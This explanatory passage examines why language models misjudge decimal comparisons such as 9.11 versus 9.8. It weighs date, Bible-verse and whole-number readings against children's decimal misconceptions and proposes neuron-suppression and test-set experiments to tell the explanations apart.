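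The verse column has a similar weakness, because a model might treat 160.11 as a Bible reference even though no such chapter exists. Errors on this pair would therefore not rule out the verse explanation. A sharp fall in errors from 140.11, which is a possible verse, to 160.11 would be good evidence for it.

The prompt-format account has no column because it predicts only that the answer to the same pair will change with the layout. To test it, researchers need to present every pair in several layouts.

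### How the existing results fit

A fixed whole-number rule would have made Llama fail on all five of Sandoval's pairs, but Llama failed on only two. Reading the decimals as Bible verses would also have made it fail on all five. Even 7.85 could be a verse, because chapter 7 of the Book of Numbers has 89 verses.

Of the explanations, reading the numbers as dates with the day first fits the results best. It predicts errors on 9.8 and 9.11, 10.9 and 10.11, and 8.7 and 8.12, and is wrong only about the last pair. Reading them with the month first also wrongly predicts an error on 3.4 and 3.25. A simpler pattern fits all five results, since both errors occur on pairs with a number ending in .11 and no correctly answered pair contains one. Five pairs are too few to choose between these patterns.

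Models also make more errors when the numbers they compare are close, as Sasaki and colleagues found for measurements. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, all the models struggled to compare numbers in different notations when one was less than about 7% larger than the other.

Larger errors on close pairs do not favour any of the explanations. In *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization*, Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2022) trained very small networks to compare the whole numbers from 1 to 9. The networks received only the two values, with no digits, tokens or text, and they showed the same pattern.

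The closeness of the numbers does not explain Sandoval's results either. Llama got the two pairs with the largest differences wrong (0.69 and 0.79) and the other three right (0.58, 0.15 and 0.05).

The gap between the decimal parts, read as whole numbers, doesn't help explain Llama's errors. If a larger gap made a wrong answer more likely, 7.85 and 7.9 should have been the hardest pair, because 85 is so much larger than 9, but Llama got that pair right.

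A preference for one reply can also hide or imitate any of these patterns. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, an informal study that took about 15 hours, tested Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT on questions of the form "Is *a* > *b*?" and allowed it to answer only yes or no.

| Decimals | Accuracy when the answer was yes | Accuracy when the answer was no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of digits | 100% | 5% | About 50% |
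| Different numbers of digits | 100% | 15% | About 58% |

The model almost always answered yes, although its overall scores look like guessing. None of the readings in the table of predictions would cause errors on decimals of the same length. A test therefore has to include equal numbers of correct yes and no answers, or ask the model to name the larger number and present each pair in both orders.

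### How education researchers sort children's mistakes

Children also say that 4.63 is larger than 4.8, and education researchers have long used sets of decimal pairs to find out why. Vicki Steinle and Kaye Stacey at the University of Melbourne have done the most thorough work. In their Decimal Comparison Test, students circle the larger number in each of 30 pairs. A class can finish it in under ten minutes, according to the university's guide, *Using Decimal Comparison Tests*.

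The researchers look at the pattern of errors instead of the total score. They group the pairs into types so that a child who consistently follows one rule should get all the pairs of a given type right or all of them wrong. A child who makes at most one error on a type scores "high" on it, and one who gets at most one pair right scores "low". The combination of high and low scores suggests which rule the child is using.

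*Exploring the right, probing questions to uncover decimal misconceptions* (Steinle and Stacey, 2003) analysed 3,531 completed tests. The table shows how often students in four of the paper's groups correctly answered a sample pair of each kind. Each pair lists the larger number first.

| Pair | Longer is larger | Longer is larger, except after a zero | Shorter is larger | Unsure beyond two decimal places |
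|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 and 4.63 | 4% | 14% | 95% | 99% |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | 99% | 98% | 1% | 93% |
| 4.7 and 4.08 | 11% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 4.4502 and 4.45 | 99% | 94% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 100% | 98% | 10% | 96% |

Most children in the first group read the digits after the point as another whole number. According to the University of Melbourne's summary, such a child is likely to expect 4.10 to come after 4.9, as it does in software versions. Children in the second group have also learned that a zero straight after the point makes a decimal small. Those in the third may be thinking of fractions or negative numbers. For example, 0.3 may seem larger than 0.4 because 1/3 is larger than 1/4. Those in the fourth often think of decimals as amounts of money.

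The percentages are partly circular, because the researchers used these answers to form the groups. The children's consistency is better evidence that the rules are real. Among the 2,331 tests with at least one error, 43% had all five pairs like 4.8 and 4.63 right, and 26% had all five wrong. Guessing would produce either result only about 6% of the time.

*Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005) reports on 3,204 Melbourne students who took the test up to seven times between Grades 4 and 10. About 40% of those who chose by length, whether they picked the longer or the shorter number as larger, were in the same group at their next test, an average of eight months later. By Grade 10, about 70% of students tested as experts. The University of Melbourne estimates that about 40% of Year 5 students and 5% of Year 10 students make "longer is larger" mistakes.

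"Shorter is larger" thinking went unnoticed for much longer. Stacey describes a British survey in which 61% of 15-year-olds could pick the largest of 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, but only 37% could pick the smallest. About a third chose 0.625 as the smallest. Those students could still answer correctly when a question happened to suit their rule.

The children's results show that people can make the 9.11 error without thinking of a date or a verse. That makes the whole-number explanation more plausible for models, but models learn from different material and may make the same error for another reason.

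Some evidence suggests that models and students tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When the smallest Qwen model chose a wrong option, it picked the students' most common one 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give about 33%. But this overlap does not show that the models and the students reasoned in the same way.

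### Using the same items on models

No published study appears to have given the Decimal Comparison Test to language models. The test includes pairs like 5.736 and 5.62, where the longer decimal is larger. Transluce's 1,280 queries include no such pairs; all of them resemble 4.8 and 4.63, where the shorter decimal is larger. Students in the "shorter is larger" group got 95% to 100% of pairs like Transluce's right, depending on the pair, but at most 4% of pairs like 5.736 and 5.62. Transluce's queries alone would therefore not distinguish these students from experts.

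For models, the test needs more than five pairs per type, because a model that guessed would still have a 19% chance of a high score on any one type. Twenty or more pairs of each type, in both orders and several layouts, would be easy to run. Researchers should also ask for only the number at first. Otherwise a model could line up the decimals in writing, as one did in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* when it added a zero to 8.9.

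The test also needs pairs such as 9.8 and 9.05. A model that picks the number with more digits will choose 9.05, but one that compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers will correctly choose 9.8, because 8 is larger than 5. The original pair, 4.7 and 4.08, can't distinguish these rules because both lead to 4.08, which has more digits and whose 08 is read as 8, larger than 7.

Pairs like 4.4502 and 4.45 would be especially useful for testing recent models, which may have learned the answer to the famous question. Stacey found that about 10% of secondary students could compare ordinary decimals but failed on such pairs. Some had apparently learned a rule that worked only for the first two decimal places. A model that has learned to correct one well-known kind of error could have a similar weakness.

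These items can show which rule a model follows, but not whether associations with dates or verses lead it to that rule. Two further experiments could help test for such an influence.

### Comparing possible and impossible dates

Transluce could run the first experiment on the answers it already has. Its queries compare X.Y with X.Z, and every number in them could be a Bible verse, but some of the pairs could not be dates.

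| X | Z | Can both numbers be dates? | Pairs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 10–12 | Yes, in either order | 144 | 576 |
| 1–12 | 13 | Only with the month first | 48 | 192 |
| 13–20 | 10–12 | Only with the day first | 96 | 384 |
| 13–20 | 13 | No | 32 | 128 |

If the date reading matters, the model should make fewer errors on the 128 queries that cannot be dates. A simple comparison would be misleading, though, because all of those queries also have a larger X and end in 13. Suppose that *e*₁ to *e*₄ are the error rates in the four rows. If X and Z affect errors separately and dates do not matter, then

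*e*₄ ≈ *e*₂ + *e*₃ − *e*₁

Suppose the error rates in the first three rows were 50%, 47% and 46%. The fourth should then be about 43%. A rate of 15% would suggest that dates matter, provided the model accepts either date order.

The existing set can reveal only a large effect, because the standard error of this comparison is about 13 percentage points if each of the 320 pairs counts as one independent observation. A larger set could use values of X from 1 to 40, leaving out 31 because some months have only 30 days, and values of Z from 10 to 28. With Y still between 6 and 9, that gives 2,964 pairs, of which 1,836 are possible verses but impossible dates.

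The larger set would also allow a more specific test of the date reading. If the model puts the month first, errors should drop suddenly when X goes from 12 to 13. If it puts the day first, they should drop suddenly when Z goes from 12 to 13, or when X passes 30. The verse and whole-number readings don't predict a sudden change at any of these points.

Researchers should then repeat the queries with only the date neurons suppressed, and again with only the Bible neurons suppressed. If the date neurons cause errors by making the model read the numbers as dates, suppressing them should reduce errors mainly on pairs that could be dates. Suppressing the Bible neurons should reduce errors about equally on pairs that could be dates and pairs that couldn't.

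### Suppressing neurons when the longer decimal is larger

The second experiment would test whether Transluce's repair improved the comparison or only made the model more likely to choose shorter decimals. A similar doubt applies to *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, which raised Gemma's accuracy by switching off 50 of the 9,216 neurons in the last layer. These neurons were chosen because they pushed the model towards wrong answers, regardless of the concepts they represented. Since most of those wrong answers were an unjustified "yes", much of the gain may have come from weakening the model's preference for "yes".

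The experiment needs three sets of pairs, each with X from 1 to 20:

1. The shorter decimal ends in 8 or 9 and the longer in 11, 12 or 13, as in 9.8 and 9.11. The shorter is larger.
2. The shorter decimal ends in 0 or 1 and the longer in 11, 12 or 13, as in 9.1 and 9.11. The longer is larger.
3. The shorter decimal ends in 8 or 9 and the longer in 03, 04 or 05, as in 9.8 and 9.05. The shorter is larger, and its ending is also the larger whole number.

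Each set has 120 pairs. Two question templates and both orders of the numbers make 480 queries per set, or 1,440 in all. For every query, researchers would measure the longer decimal's lead,

*L* = log *P*(longer) − log *P*(shorter)

where *P* is the probability of the complete answer. They would then suppress the same 500 Bible neurons as Transluce and measure *L* again. The lead is more informative than accuracy alone because it can reveal a shift that is too small to change the answer.

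The table shows how *L* should change, depending on what the neurons had been contributing.

| Example | Right answer | A general push towards longer decimals | A push towards the later verse or larger whole number | Noise that weakened the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| 9.1 and 9.11 | 9.11 | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| 9.8 and 9.05 | 9.8 | Falls | Rises | Falls |

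Transluce tested only pairs like those in the first row, where all three possibilities predict the same change. Testing pairs like those in the second row would show whether suppression helps the right answer when that answer is the longer decimal. Testing the third row would separate a preference for length from a preference for the later or larger ending. The prediction for the third row is less certain because 9.05 looks more like a time of day than a verse, so *L* might stay the same instead of rising.

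Suppressing unrelated neurons that are equally active on these queries would show whether the changes are specific to the Bible neurons. If they are, and the results match the middle column of predictions, researchers should repeat the experiment with X above 150, where the number cannot be a chapter and verse. Seeing the same changes would suggest that the "Bible" neurons help the model order numbers in general. Much smaller changes would be the best evidence so far that the model had been treating 9.11 as a verse.
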